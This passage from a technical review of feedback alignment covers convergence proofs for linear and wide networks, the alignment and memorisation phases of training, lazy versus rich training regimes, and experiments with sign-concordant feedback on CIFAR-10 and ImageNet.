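Starting near zero matters for another reason. Garg and Vempala (2021) point out in *How and When Random Feedback Works* that the overlap between forward and feedback weights can shrink before it grows. If the two-weight network starts at A = −1 and W = 0, the hidden activity has the wrong sign, so the output weight W moves away from B and reaches −0.5 before it turns round. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.33, climbs to 0.71, and then goes to zero, with A ≈ 1.52 and W ≈ 0.66.

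### When the error is certain to reach zero

Lillicrap and colleagues proved that larger linear networks reach zero error under certain conditions. The targets must be a linear function of the inputs, y\* = Tx, and the inputs must be whitened, meaning that their entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Write E = T − WA for the difference between the target matrix and the network's own. Averaged over the data, feedback alignment is then

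dA/dt = BE

dW/dt = EAᵀ

If C = 0 and the columns of B are linearly independent, E goes to zero. The columns can be independent only if there are at least as many hidden neurons as outputs, and in that case a random B has independent columns with probability 1. The condition C = 0 holds for every B only if all the forward weights start at zero.

When the hidden layer is smaller than the input layer, the theorem implies learning in the hidden layer as well as the output layer. Random input weights would discard some input directions that the target depends on, and no choice of W could recover them. So if the error reaches zero, A must have learned something useful from the signal that came through B.

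The proof follows the quantity V = ‖BE‖², the sum of the squared entries of BE. Differentiating it and using the conserved relation gives

dV/dt = −2‖BEAᵀ‖² − ‖AᵀBE‖²

The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the input weights. The second is a square only because we can use the relation to replace BW + WᵀBᵀ with AAᵀ. A nonzero C would add a term that could be positive, but with C = 0, V never rises. The rest of the proof shows that A stays bounded, so V cannot keep changing forever, and that the error converges to zero. The weights can stop changing only where BE = 0, which means E = 0 when the columns of B are independent.

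Baldi and colleagues removed two of the conditions. Their proof allows any starting weights and needs only that no input is a linear combination of the others. It uses a different quantity, whose total (the trace of their matrix expression) is

Q = ‖BW‖² − 2⟨A, BT⟩

Here ⟨A, BT⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and T is the best linear fit to the data. With whitened inputs, Q changes at the rate −2‖BE‖² from any starting weights. Because A stays bounded, Q cannot fall without limit, so BE must go to zero. Baldi and colleagues prove that the network's function WA converges whenever the columns of B are linearly independent. Their proof that A and W each converge covers only a few small architectures.

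In the two-weight network, Q is W² − 2A. In the previous section's run, which started from A = 0.5 and W = −1, the loss rose before it fell, but Q fell steadily from 0 to about −3.4.

So feedback alignment always decreases Q, even though its update is not the gradient of Q or of any other function. For example, at A = 1 and W = 0.5, the downhill gradient of Q is (2, −1), while the rule moves the weights in the direction (0.5, 0.5). These directions are less than 90° apart, which is enough for Q to fall. By the theorem on Lyapunov functions, the rule is therefore natural gradient descent on Q, under some metric, wherever the weights are still moving. This version does not require averaging the loss over a window of time, but Q contains T, so we can't write Q down without already knowing the solution.

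The number of hidden neurons also matters. Garg and Vempala study the equivalent problem of approximating a matrix by the product of two thinner ones. They prove that feedback alignment finds the optimal solution if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the rank of the target matrix (the number of independent directions in it). With a narrower hidden layer, no rule can reach zero error, but gradient descent finds the best approximation, while feedback alignment can end far from it. They simulated this case with a 500 × 500 target of full rank and 50 hidden neurons. When the hidden layer is this narrow, B has more columns than rows, so BE = 0 no longer implies E = 0. Some errors never reach the hidden layer, and training can stop while they remain.

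### The original experiments

The first network that Lillicrap and colleagues trained, a 30-20-10 linear network, nearly met the conditions of their theorem. The inputs were independent Gaussian numbers, the initial forward weights lay between −0.01 and 0.01, and the entries of B lay between −0.5 and 0.5. They tuned the learning rate by hand for each rule. The angle between Be and Wᵀe shrank during training but never reached zero, so learning with B matched backpropagation's speed on this problem without close agreement between the two vectors.

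The theorem doesn't cover the digit experiment, because the hidden and output neurons were nonlinear. Lillicrap and colleagues chose the learning rate and initial weights to suit backpropagation and used the same values for feedback alignment. But they chose the scale of B by hand and used the test images when setting the initial weights, which is another reason not to treat feedback alignment's slightly lower error rate (2.1%, against 2.4% for backpropagation) as strong evidence that it works better.

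They also deleted a random half of the entries in each of W and B, so any given pair of hidden and output neurons had a 25% chance of being connected in both directions. Feedback alignment still reached 2.4%.

The third experiment tested whether random feedback could train more than one hidden layer. The targets came from a random-weight network with layers of 30, 20, 10 and 10 neurons. Lillicrap and colleagues trained networks with one and with two hidden layers to imitate it, 20 times each. Backpropagation and feedback alignment both reached a lower error with the extra layer. The 2016 paper added a control in which the first layer of weights was frozen, which confirmed that feedback alignment was making useful changes there.

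The 2016 paper also trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,500 neurons that produced random spikes, with the forward and feedback pathways running at the same time. The network misclassified 1.8% of the digits.

Lillicrap and colleagues also noticed that when the linear network's weights start near zero, W comes to act like the pseudoinverse of B, the matrix that comes closest to undoing B. If B were the pseudoinverse of W, the hidden layer would receive the signal of the Gauss–Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In their simulations, the feedback alignment signal soon made a smaller angle with this Gauss–Newton signal than with backpropagation's signal.

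They support this with a proof for training on a single example from zero weights, in which the feedback alignment signal and the Gauss–Newton signal point in the same direction. But in that case W is the product of one column and one row, and backpropagation's signal also points in that direction. The proof therefore doesn't show whether W becomes more like the pseudoinverse of B or its transpose. The evidence for the pseudoinverse comes from the simulations.

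### Align, then memorise

*Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2021) describes how alignment and learning unfold in a nonlinear network. A "teacher" network with random weights supplies the targets, and a "student" network with one hidden layer and one output learns to match it. The student sees a new random input at every step. When the inputs have very many dimensions, a small set of differential equations predicts the student's test error throughout training, and simulations with 500-dimensional inputs agree closely.

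They find that training has two phases. In the alignment phase, the output weights grow in the direction of the feedback weights B, at a rate that rises in proportion to time. (In the smallest network, too, A initially grows like t and W like t²/2.) By the time the error plateaus, the output weights point almost exactly along B. The hidden layer then receives nearly the same signal as in backpropagation, but the output layer is only a scaled copy of B and can't fit the teacher.

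In the memorisation phase, the output weights move away from B and towards the values that fit the teacher, so alignment and error both fall. The name "memorisation" is slightly misleading, because the student never receives the same input twice and its error on new inputs goes to zero.

W has to align with an arbitrary random vector, but it can still match the teacher because there are many perfect solutions. The neurons in this experiment use an S-shaped function that is symmetric about zero, so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged. With two hidden neurons, every solution has four such versions.

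Backpropagation can end at any of the equally good solutions, depending on the initial weights. Feedback alignment ends at the one that agrees most with B, where each output weight has the same sign as its feedback weight. The alignment phase sets these signs, and the later phase adjusts the sizes of the weights. Refinetti and colleagues call this selection "degeneracy breaking".

ReLU neurons are a useful test of this explanation because flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights changes the network's output. A ReLU student can therefore succeed only if enough of its feedback weights have the signs the solution needs. Refinetti and colleagues trained students with three hidden neurons on a teacher with two, whose output weights were both positive. The students reached zero error when two of the feedback weights were positive, and got stuck when one or none was. They can't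 escape because, by the relation Robertson and Koyejo proved, the product of a neuron's output weight and its feedback weight can't become appreciably negative when the initial weights are small, so the output weight keeps the sign of the feedback weight.

Extra hidden neurons make this problem much less likely. For this teacher, a student with two hidden neurons has a 25% chance of drawing at least two positive feedback weights, while a student with eight has a 96% chance. In the experiments, almost every ReLU student with four times as many neurons as its teacher learned perfectly.

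Refinetti and colleagues then looked for the same effect in networks with four layers of weights, trained with direct feedback alignment on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained pairs of networks from different initial weights but with the same feedback matrices, and measured the cosine of the angle between the final weights. The cosine was between 0.5 and 1 with direct feedback alignment, but at most 0.01 with backpropagation, which means the final weights were essentially unrelated. The difference is good evidence that the feedback weights largely determine which solution the network reaches.

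The two phases are not always separate. Garg and Vempala analyse a variant of feedback alignment that sets W to its best value for the current A at every moment, instead of changing it gradually. In this variant, the overlap measured by the matrix BW + WᵀBᵀ never falls in any direction. Even so, in some simulations the error they track rises and falls many times, without clear phases.

The error provably goes to zero eventually. Whenever it rises, it does so because W and B disagree along particular directions, and the rise increases their overlap in those directions and nearby ones, so the same disagreement can cause only a limited further increase. In one run, the error went to zero even though the matrix never became positive in every direction. The proof covers only the variant, but ordinary feedback alignment behaved similarly when W started at its best value.

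### Alignment with several hidden layers

The mechanism extends to deeper networks. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, prove that in a deep linear network the conserved relation holds between every pair of neighbouring layers, with the lower layer in place of A, the upper layer in place of W, and the upper layer's feedback matrix in place of B.

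For a chain with one linear neuron per layer, Baldi and colleagues showed that each weight is a quadratic function of the weight before it. They also proved that the chain reaches the lowest possible error from any starting weights, as long as no feedback weight is zero.

In a suitably initialised linear network, backpropagation keeps the relative strengths of the different directions the same in every layer. Boeshertz and colleagues show that feedback alignment can square these relative strengths from each layer to the next, because of the squares in the relations above. Their exact result requires layers of equal width, feedback matrices that only rotate and rescale, C = 0 and a symmetric BW. A direction with half the strength of the strongest one in the first layer would then have a quarter in the second, a sixteenth in the third and 1/256 in the fourth. Errors in the weaker directions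 would get much smaller corrections.

Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021), in *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, prove that feedback alignment converges in deep linear networks and give explicit rates. They also find that, in shallow linear networks, some initial weights cause the rule to learn negligible components of the task before the main ones, which they call "implicit anti-regularization". Other initial weights roughly reverse this order, so initialization affects what the network learns first as well as whether it aligns.

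Alignment also depends on the data. In a linear network that starts at zero, the output weights have the form W = SBᵀ, where S is a square matrix with one row per output. Refinetti and colleagues show that S is a sum of products of past errors, weighted by how similar their inputs were. When the errors at different outputs are uncorrelated and about equally large, S is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so W is close to a multiple of Bᵀ.

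In a three-layer ReLU network with two outputs, alignment at the end of training was weaker when the two targets were correlated or had different variances. Shuffling the labels of some CIFAR-10 images delayed alignment. The network at first gave all ten classes equal probability, which correlated its errors, and alignment began only once it started to fit the shuffled labels.

In the deeper nonlinear networks, the layers align in order from the bottom up. In a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels shuffled, alignment peaked after about 1,000 passes through the data in the second layer of weights and after about 2,000 in the third. It then fell in both layers as they fit the data, but kept rising in the last layer. The last layer matters most because the signals to all the layers below it depend on its weights, so the updates kept getting closer to those of backpropagation.

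These results all concern networks where alignment appears. Song and colleagues found that in very wide networks, the error can go to zero while the alignment vanishes.

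## When training converges without alignment

Song and colleagues prove that the error of a wide enough network goes to zero exponentially fast during training, even though the network's forward and feedback weights stay almost perpendicular. Changes to the output weights account for nearly all of the drop in error.

Their network has one hidden layer of p neurons and one output, and it trains on n examples:

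y = (1/√p) Σⱼ Wⱼ f(aⱼ·x)

Here aⱼ is the list of input weights of hidden neuron j, Wⱼ is its output weight, and f is a smooth, bounded function such as tanh. Each neuron also has a fixed feedback weight Bⱼ. All the weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1. Dividing by √p keeps the typical size of the output about the same for any number of neurons.

Let e be the list of errors on the n examples. If p is large enough compared with n, then with high probability every step satisfies

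|e(t+1)| ≤ (1 − ηγ/4) |e(t)|

where γ is a positive number that depends on the data. No weight moves further from its starting value than about n/√p (up to a logarithmic factor), and the cosine of the angle between W and B is at most of order n/√p.

### Two kernels

In the smallest network the error changed at the rate −(A² + WB)e, with A² coming from the output weight and WB from the hidden weight. The same split works for n examples:

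e(t+1) ≈ e(t) − η(G + H)e(t)

G and H are n × n matrices called kernels. The entry for examples k and l gives the effect of an error on example l on the output for example k. G collects the effect of changing the output weights and H the effect of changing the hidden weights:

Gₖₗ = (1/p) Σⱼ f(aⱼ·xₖ) f(aⱼ·xₗ)

Hₖₗ = (xₖ·xₗ/p) Σⱼ WⱼBⱼ f′(aⱼ·xₖ) f′(aⱼ·xₗ)

G can't have a negative eigenvalue, because each entry is an average of products of the same hidden activities. Its eigenvalues are all positive if the n examples produce linearly independent patterns of hidden activity, which is easy when there are far more neurons than examples. Song and colleagues assume this, and γ is their lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of G, averaged over random starting weights. When γ is positive, the output weights alone can fit any set of targets.

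In backpropagation, H contains Wⱼ² in place of WⱼBⱼ. These squares average about 1, and H has no negative eigenvalues either. In feedback alignment, the products WⱼBⱼ are negative as often as positive, so they mostly cancel. With 10,000 hidden neurons, their average is typically about 0.01 in size. H may have negative eigenvalues, and the hidden updates then make some errors worse, but H is too small to matter because, with high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of G is at least 3γ/4 at the start, while the size of H is at most γ/4.

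The rest of the proof shows that both kernels stay near their starting values. As long as the error falls exponentially, its total over training is finite. Every weight update also carries a factor 1/√p, so no single weight moves far. The kernels therefore hardly change, which keeps the error falling exponentially. The weights can still fit the data because there are p of these small changes. Each is of order 1/√p and reaches the output through another factor 1/√p, so their combined effect on the output does not shrink as p grows.

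This also explains why the cosine stays small. For fixed γ, the vector of output weights moves a distance of order n at most. It starts almost perpendicular to B with length about √p, so it can't turn far.

The proof treats H as a disturbance that has to stay small, so it would work just as well if the hidden weights never changed and H were zero.

### How wide the theorem needs the network to be

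The theorem requires p to be at least a constant times n⁴ log p / γ⁴. The constant is unspecified, and γ can't exceed 1 for tanh neurons. Setting both to 1 is generous as far as γ is concerned, and gives these widths:

| Training examples | Hidden neurons required | n/√p at that width |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.0002 |
| 60,000 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.000002 |

The last row corresponds to the size of the MNIST training set, on which Song and colleagues used a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. No real network is close to the range the theorem covers.

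However, the condition is only sufficient, and the fourth power probably reflects the proof method more than how networks behave. For linear networks, a separate version of the theorem requires a width of order d log d, where d is the number of inputs. The simulations also show the effect at modest widths. Song and colleagues trained linear, ReLU and tanh networks with 150 inputs and 200 to 12,800 hidden neurons on 50 examples, with 50 runs per setting. Without regularisation, the final alignment in all three kinds of network shrank towards zero as the width grew.

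Garg and Vempala argue that alignment is still robust at the network sizes people typically use. The two positions are compatible, since they differ over which networks to call typical.

### Shrinking the output weights

Alignment returns if the output weights decay. Song and colleagues multiply W by a factor slightly below 1 at every step, which is weight decay applied to the output layer only. It needs no extra information at the synapse, so the rule remains local. In a linear network, the output weights at any time are then a sum of three parts:

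- the starting weights W(0), shrunk by all the decay so far
- a part that comes from the random starting weights of the hidden layer
- a multiple of B, which grows when the errors at different times resemble one another

Without decay, W(0) keeps its length of about √p and is much larger than the multiple of B. Decay removes W(0) and also prevents the network from fitting its targets, so the error persists in roughly the same direction and the multiple of B keeps growing.

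Their theorem uses strong decay up to a cutoff time and none afterwards. If the inputs are close to perpendicular and of similar length, the cosine between W and B eventually stays above a positive constant that does not depend on the width, the number of examples, the number of inputs or the learning rate. The cutoff time grows in proportion to √p, where p is the width. Each step changes an input weight by an amount of order 1/√p, so by the cutoff the input weights can move by an amount that does not shrink with width. Decay thus moves the network away from its random starting point, which has much the same effect as starting from near-zero weights in the linear convergence theorem of Lillicrap and colleagues.

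For nonlinear networks, Song and colleagues prove only that the error converges when the total decay is limited, and the evidence for alignment is experimental. On MNIST, stronger decay improved alignment and slightly raised test accuracy. In the small simulations, constant decay left a final error roughly proportional to its strength, and dropout, which silences random neurons during training, did not preserve alignment in wide networks.

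### Copying the weights once

Another remedy is to make H useful from the start by setting B to a copy of the starting output weights. H then begins as it would in backpropagation, and it stays that way because the forward weights barely move. In *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop*, Boopathy and Fiete (2021) prove that, at any depth, a network with feedback fixed at its starting values computes the same function throughout training as one trained by gradient descent as the width goes to infinity. The gap between the two functions shrinks like one over the square root of the width.

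They tested the rule on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. On CIFAR-10 it came close to gradient descent in the widest networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its training loss tracked that of gradient descent until about 150,000 steps, while ordinary feedback alignment and DFA lagged well behind. All the methods had low accuracy by normal standards, because this way of training leaves the hidden layers close to random.

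The rule still needs weight transport once, and its advantage is less reliable in ordinary networks. Robertson and Koyejo trained a small convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-100. With 10 classes, copied feedback reached 61.6% accuracy, against 55.2% for independent random feedback and 75.8% for gradient descent. With 50 classes, the figures were 34.1%, 32.6% and 50.6%. On 25 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a larger network did worse with copied feedback (35.3%) than with random feedback (40.1%).

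### Lazy and rich training

Hidden layers can learn even in infinitely wide networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, analyse such networks with an adjustable "richness" κ. The output is divided by κ times the number of neurons p, so a larger κ forces the weights to move further before the output reaches its target. When κ is close to zero, training is "lazy" and the hidden activity stays as it was at the start. Dividing by √p, as Song and colleagues do, is the same as setting κ = 1/√p, which goes to zero as the network widens.

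Bordelon and Pehlevan also vary ρ, the correlation between the feedback weights and the starting forward weights. Ordinary feedback alignment has ρ = 0, and feedback copied from the starting forward weights has ρ = 1. In lazy training, each layer's contribution to learning is its contribution under backpropagation multiplied by ρ for every step down from the output. With ρ = 0.5 and three hidden layers, the four sets of weights, starting from the output, contribute 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 of what they would under backpropagation. With ρ = 0, only the output weights contribute, so feedback alignment and DFA are both indistinguishable from training the output weights alone.

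Boeshertz and colleagues find a related asymmetry in deep linear networks of any width. The change in the network's overall input-output matrix is a sum with one term per layer. The output layer's term cannot raise the loss. Every other term contains the product of the forward weights above that layer and the feedback weights that replace them, and this product can make the term raise or lower the loss.

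With more richness the hidden layers begin to matter. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve one case exactly: a linear network with one hidden layer, one output, and training inputs that are perpendicular and equally long. Let s be the distance that the hidden activity has moved along B, which is κ times the error accumulated so far. The size of the output then satisfies

κ × output = s + ρs + s³/2

The term s comes from output weights that learn to use the random starting activity. The term ρs comes from the starting output weights acting on the moved activity, and it vanishes unless B resembles those weights. The term s³/2 exists only because the output weights have turned towards B and the hidden activity has moved along it. For a target of size 1, training ends at these values:

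| Richness κ | Starting correlation ρ | Final cosine between W and B | Strength of the target pattern in the hidden activity (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.51 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 2.29 |

All four networks reach zero error. In the first row, the s³/2 term supplies only half a percent of the final output, so freezing the hidden layer would have made little difference. In the third row, the term supplies about half of the output.

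The last two rows show that better alignment can go with less feature learning. With copied feedback, the cosine starts at 1 and most of that alignment remains, but hidden activity changes less. The ρs term lets the output reach the target with a smaller s, so the error reaches zero with less change in the hidden layer. Backpropagation at κ = 3 ends with a strength of 3.16, almost the same as feedback alignment with independent weights. The two diverge at greater richness, where the change in hidden activity grows in proportion to κ for backpropagation and to κ^(2/3) for feedback alignment.

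Simulations of nonlinear networks also agree with the theory. In a tanh network with three hidden layers of 4,000 neurons, trained by DFA, greater richness sped up training and increased the agreement between the DFA signal and backpropagation's.

### Alignment dominance

The exact solutions above apply at infinite width. Robertson and Koyejo look for a condition that guarantees convergence at any width. An alignment angle below 90° is not enough, because the angle could drift towards 90° or the updates could fade while the error is still large. They therefore require a minimum rate of progress, which they call alignment dominance. If F is the change that the rule makes and L\* is the lowest possible loss, then at every point on the path

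−∇L·F ≥ α (L − L\*)^β

for some positive α and β. The left side is the rate at which the loss falls. With L\* = 0 and β = 1, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−αt). With β = 2 it is at most 1/(αt + 1/L(0)), so for α = 1 and a starting loss of 1 it is below 0.1 after 9 units of time and below 0.01 after 99.

The difficulty is to show that a rule meets the condition. Robertson and Koyejo do so for a two-class problem and a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU neurons, which pass on a small fraction of negative inputs instead of none. All the output weights and feedback weights start at 1, and each neuron's list of input weights starts shorter than √2. The conserved relation then gives, for each neuron,

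WⱼBⱼ = ½|aⱼ|² + 1 − ½|aⱼ(0)|²

If |aⱼ(0)| is below √2, the right side is positive, so no output weight ever changes sign and every hidden neuron always receives a teaching signal of the correct sign. Convergence also depends on the data. One sufficient condition is that examples from the same class have positive inner products and examples from different classes have negative ones, so that an update for one example also helps the others.

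These are strong assumptions. The two classes are so well separated that a network with no hidden layer could tell them apart. Because B equals W at the start, the theorem shows how a network keeps its alignment but not how it acquires it. The theorem guarantees a cosine of only 1/√p, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their theory bounds alignment without explaining why it increases.

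### Too few hidden neurons

Feedback alignment can end far from the best solution in the narrow linear networks of the previous section. Training stops at a point where BE = 0. Since E = T − WA, BT = (BW)A at that point, so the hidden neurons must respond to the input directions given by the rows of BT. Each row is a random mixture of the directions that the task uses, weighted by their importance. Garg and Vempala prove that, for a random B, the network reaches the best solution available from these mixtures. Backpropagation instead finds the most important directions.

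The difference matters only when the hidden layer is narrower than the rank of T, since otherwise the mixtures cover every direction the task uses. Garg and Vempala construct a task in which k strong directions carry half of the squared size of T and many weak directions share the other half. With k hidden neurons, gradient descent captures all the strong directions and leaves an error of 0.5 out of 1. Feedback alignment leaves an error of at least 0.74 with 99% probability, because the weak directions take up part of every mixture.

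In another example, feedback alignment and gradient descent reach almost the same error but learn different features. The network has one hidden neuron, and T has 10,000 directions, the strongest of size 1 and the rest of size 0.5. Feedback alignment's error is at most 1.0008 times that of gradient descent, but with high probability the input weights learned by the two methods are at least 85° apart. The errors are close because one neuron can remove at most 1 from a total squared error of about 2,500. Garg and Vempala note that, in this linear problem, such a difference arises only when even the best possible error is large.

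### Error, alignment and features

Error convergence, weight alignment and feature learning in the hidden layers therefore need separate measurements. The loss measures only convergence. A lazy network with random feedback can reach zero loss without aligning its weights or learning features, and one with copied feedback can reach zero loss with excellent alignment but almost unchanged features.

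A good alignment angle does not guarantee good performance either, a 2023 finding by Chu and Bacho that is cited in *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026). Large changes in the hidden layers don't prove learning. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) describes a network trained by DFA on images with new random labels in every batch, which left it nothing to learn. Its accuracy stayed at chance, but the size of its final hidden layer's activity grew from about 9 to 14,500 in three passes through the data. Since the output weights can fit so much on their own, a more direct test of the hidden layers is to compare the trained network with one whose hidden layers stay at their random starting values.

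## Feedback that keeps only the signs of the weights

With random feedback, the products of forward and feedback weights mostly cancel at the start of training, but they can't cancel if every feedback weight has the same sign as the matching forward weight. In the one-output networks of Song and colleagues, the kernel H would then have no negative eigenvalues, so the hidden updates would help from the first step, before the forward weights have aligned with the feedback weights B. However, the feedback path then needs one bit of information about every forward weight, its sign.

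### Three kinds of sign-concordant feedback

Liao, Leibo and Poggio (2016), in *How Important Is Weight Symmetry in Backpropagation?*, tested three versions:

- uniform sizes: every feedback weight is +1 or −1
- fixed random sizes: each feedback weight gets a random size between 0 and 1 before training and keeps it
- redrawn random sizes: every feedback weight gets a new random size after each batch

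In all three, a feedback weight changes sign whenever its forward partner does.

None of these rules is the gradient of a loss. In the two-neuron example with output weights 0.8 and 0.6, uniform feedback is (1, 1), and the off-diagonal entries of BW are 0.6 and 0.8, so they fail the symmetry test, which requires them to be equal. Even so, the angle between (1, 1) and backpropagation's signal (0.8, 0.6) is only 8°.

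### The angle before training

Larger networks have a typical angle that we can calculate. Take a wide hidden layer whose output weights are independent Gaussian numbers. The inner product of Be and Wᵀe is a sum over pairs of one forward and one feedback weight. Pairs that belong to different connections have unrelated signs and average to zero. Pairs that belong to the same connection always contribute a positive amount. Dividing by the lengths of the two signals gives

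cos θ ≈ (mean |W| × mean |B|) / √(mean W² × mean B²)

For Gaussian weights with variance 1, the mean of |W| is √(2/π). If the feedback weights all have the same size, the cosine is therefore about 0.80, an angle of 37°. Anderson and Berg (2017), in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, derived the same angle between a random vector and the vector of its signs to explain why networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 can work. They also trained such a network on CIFAR-10 and found angles close to 37° between its binary weights and the continuous weights they came from, though the angles were slightly larger in the higher layers.

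Random sizes for the feedback weights reduce their cosine with the forward weights because they add unrelated variation. The cosine is 2/π ≈ 0.64 for independent Gaussian sizes and 0.69 for the sizes Liao and colleagues used, which were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If only a fraction q of the feedback weights have the same sign as their forward weights, each mismatched pair subtracts from the cosine what a matched pair would add, so the cosine is multiplied by 2q − 1. It is halved when three quarters of the signs match and is zero when half do.

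With several layers, both signals pass down through one weight matrix after another. If the weights of each layer are independent of the signals arriving from above, the cosine shrinks by the same factor at every layer:

| Sizes of the feedback weights | One layer | One layer, 75% of signs agree | Five layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Random, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
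| Random Gaussian | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With uniform sizes, ten layers leave an angle of 84°, so the lowest layer would get very little useful signal.

This estimate holds only before training, because training makes the weights and the signals depend on each other. Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott (2018), in *Feedback Alignment in Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured the angles in each layer during training with sign-concordant feedback. The angles quickly dropped below 90°, rose slightly and then levelled off at roughly 45°. Deep networks therefore end up much better aligned than the estimate suggests.

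### Errors that get the wrong signal

Some papers make stronger claims for matching signs. Yang and Li (2022) write in *A Computational Framework of Cortical Microcircuits Approximates Sign-concordant Random Backpropagation* that matching signs "always guarantees" a positive inner product eᵀWBe, which would put the feedback signal within 90° of backpropagation's for every error e.

The claim holds for a network with one output, where e is a single number and the inner product is e² times a sum of positive terms. It also holds on average over errors with no preferred direction, because the average inner product is proportional to the sum of the products of corresponding forward and feedback weights, and these products are positive.

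When a network has several outputs, feedback weights with the same signs as the output weights can still change a hidden neuron in the wrong direction for individual errors. Suppose a neuron has output weights (1, 0.1) and feedback weights (0.1, 1), and the error is (1, −1). Backpropagation sends the neuron 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but the feedback weights send 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The two signals have opposite signs for 44% of all error directions, since the two weight vectors are 79° apart and 79/180 ≈ 0.44. This can also happen when the feedback weights are all the same size. With feedback weights (1, 1) and error (1, −2), backpropagation sends 0.8 and the feedback weights send −1.

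Errors for which the feedback signal opposes the true signal are rare when the hidden layer has many more neurons than the layer above. If the layer above is wider, some always exist, barring coincidences between B and Wᵀ. If B sends an error e to zero but Wᵀ does not, and Bf points opposite to Wᵀe for a second error f, then adding a small multiple of f to e produces such an error. The feedback signal comes only from f and opposes the true signal, which comes mostly from e. In a wide layer, this takes a carefully chosen error, so it matters less in practice than the loss of accuracy with depth.

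### Results on fifteen datasets

Liao and colleagues trained small networks, with three to five layers of weights, on 14 image datasets and one speech dataset. They tried five learning rates for each combination of rule and dataset and recorded the lowest validation error.

Uniform feedback alone failed on all the image datasets. On CIFAR-10 its error was 90%, which is chance for ten classes. Feedback weights of size 1 are far larger than typical forward weights, so the signal grew at every layer as it moved backward and often exploded. Dividing the feedback weights by the number of inputs stopped the explosion, but the signal then faded, and the error was 40.6%. Only the speech network, which had three fully connected layers, learned well with uniform feedback alone (23.6% error, against 23.0% for backpropagation).

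Two additions solved the problem. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's input over a batch of examples to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. "Batch Manhattan" keeps only the sign of each weight's summed update, so the size of the signal no longer matters. The errors on CIFAR-10 were:

| Feedback | Neither addition | Batch normalisation | Both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 22.7% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
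| Uniform sizes | 90.0% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| Fixed random sizes | – | – | 19.0% |
| Redrawn random sizes | – | – | 18.4% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that sign-concordant feedback does as well as backpropagation or better, but they compare it with backpropagation without either addition, which is too weak a baseline. When both methods have both additions, uniform feedback has the lower error on 7 of the 15 datasets and the higher error on 8. The gap is below two percentage points on every dataset except one of household objects, where backpropagation's error is 11 points lower. The two methods therefore tie, which is still a strong result for a rule that ignores the sizes of the weights.

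They also varied the share of matching signs, using random sizes and both additions. The predicted cosine in this table is the estimate for a single layer:

| Signs that agree | Predicted cosine | CIFAR-10 error, sizes and mismatches redrawn | CIFAR-10 error, sizes and mismatches fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 18.4% | 19.0% |
| 75% | 0.35 | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| 25% | −0.35 | 75.9% | 68.5% |
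| 0% | −0.69 | 71.2% | 71.4% |

With a quarter of the signs mismatched, the error rose by only about two percentage points, so the rule doesn't need exact copies of the signs. At 50% agreement, the result depends on whether the mismatches stay in place. If they do, the forward weights can adapt by growing where the signs agree and shrinking where they don't, which is probably why the network still learned. If the mismatches change with every batch, the weights have nothing stable to adapt to, as Baldi and colleagues found when they redrew random feedback weights. The error of 70.6% is worse than the roughly 58% that Liao and colleagues got by training only the last layer, so updating the hidden layers made the result worse.

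To separate the quality of the feedback from the adaptation of the forward weights, Liao and colleagues froze the last layer at random values, so that it couldn't align with B, and trained everything below it. With both additions, the error on CIFAR-10 was 78.9% for fixed random feedback and 16.7% for uniform sign feedback. This is good evidence that matched signs carry a useful signal by themselves.

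### ImageNet

By 2018 it was unclear whether any of these rules could train larger networks. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues had just reported that feedback alignment and several other brain-inspired methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) responded by testing uniform sign feedback on two standard networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and "skip connections" that carry activity past some of them. AlexNet is older and has no skip connections.

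Xiao and colleagues gave three reasons why they reached a different conclusion from Bartunov and colleagues. The earlier study had not tested sign-concordant feedback. It had also used networks with separate weights for every position in the image, which is closer to biology but takes so much memory that the networks had to be small. The third reason applies only to random feedback, which did better when Xiao and colleagues trained the last layer by backpropagation, though still far worse than sign feedback.

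*Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with all three ways of setting the sizes of the feedback weights. The table gives the share of validation images for which the network's first guess among 1,000 classes was wrong.

| Experiment | Backpropagation | Sign-concordant feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 33.1% | 37.9% (uniform) |
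| Xiao and colleagues, AlexNet | 49.2% | 47.6% (uniform) |
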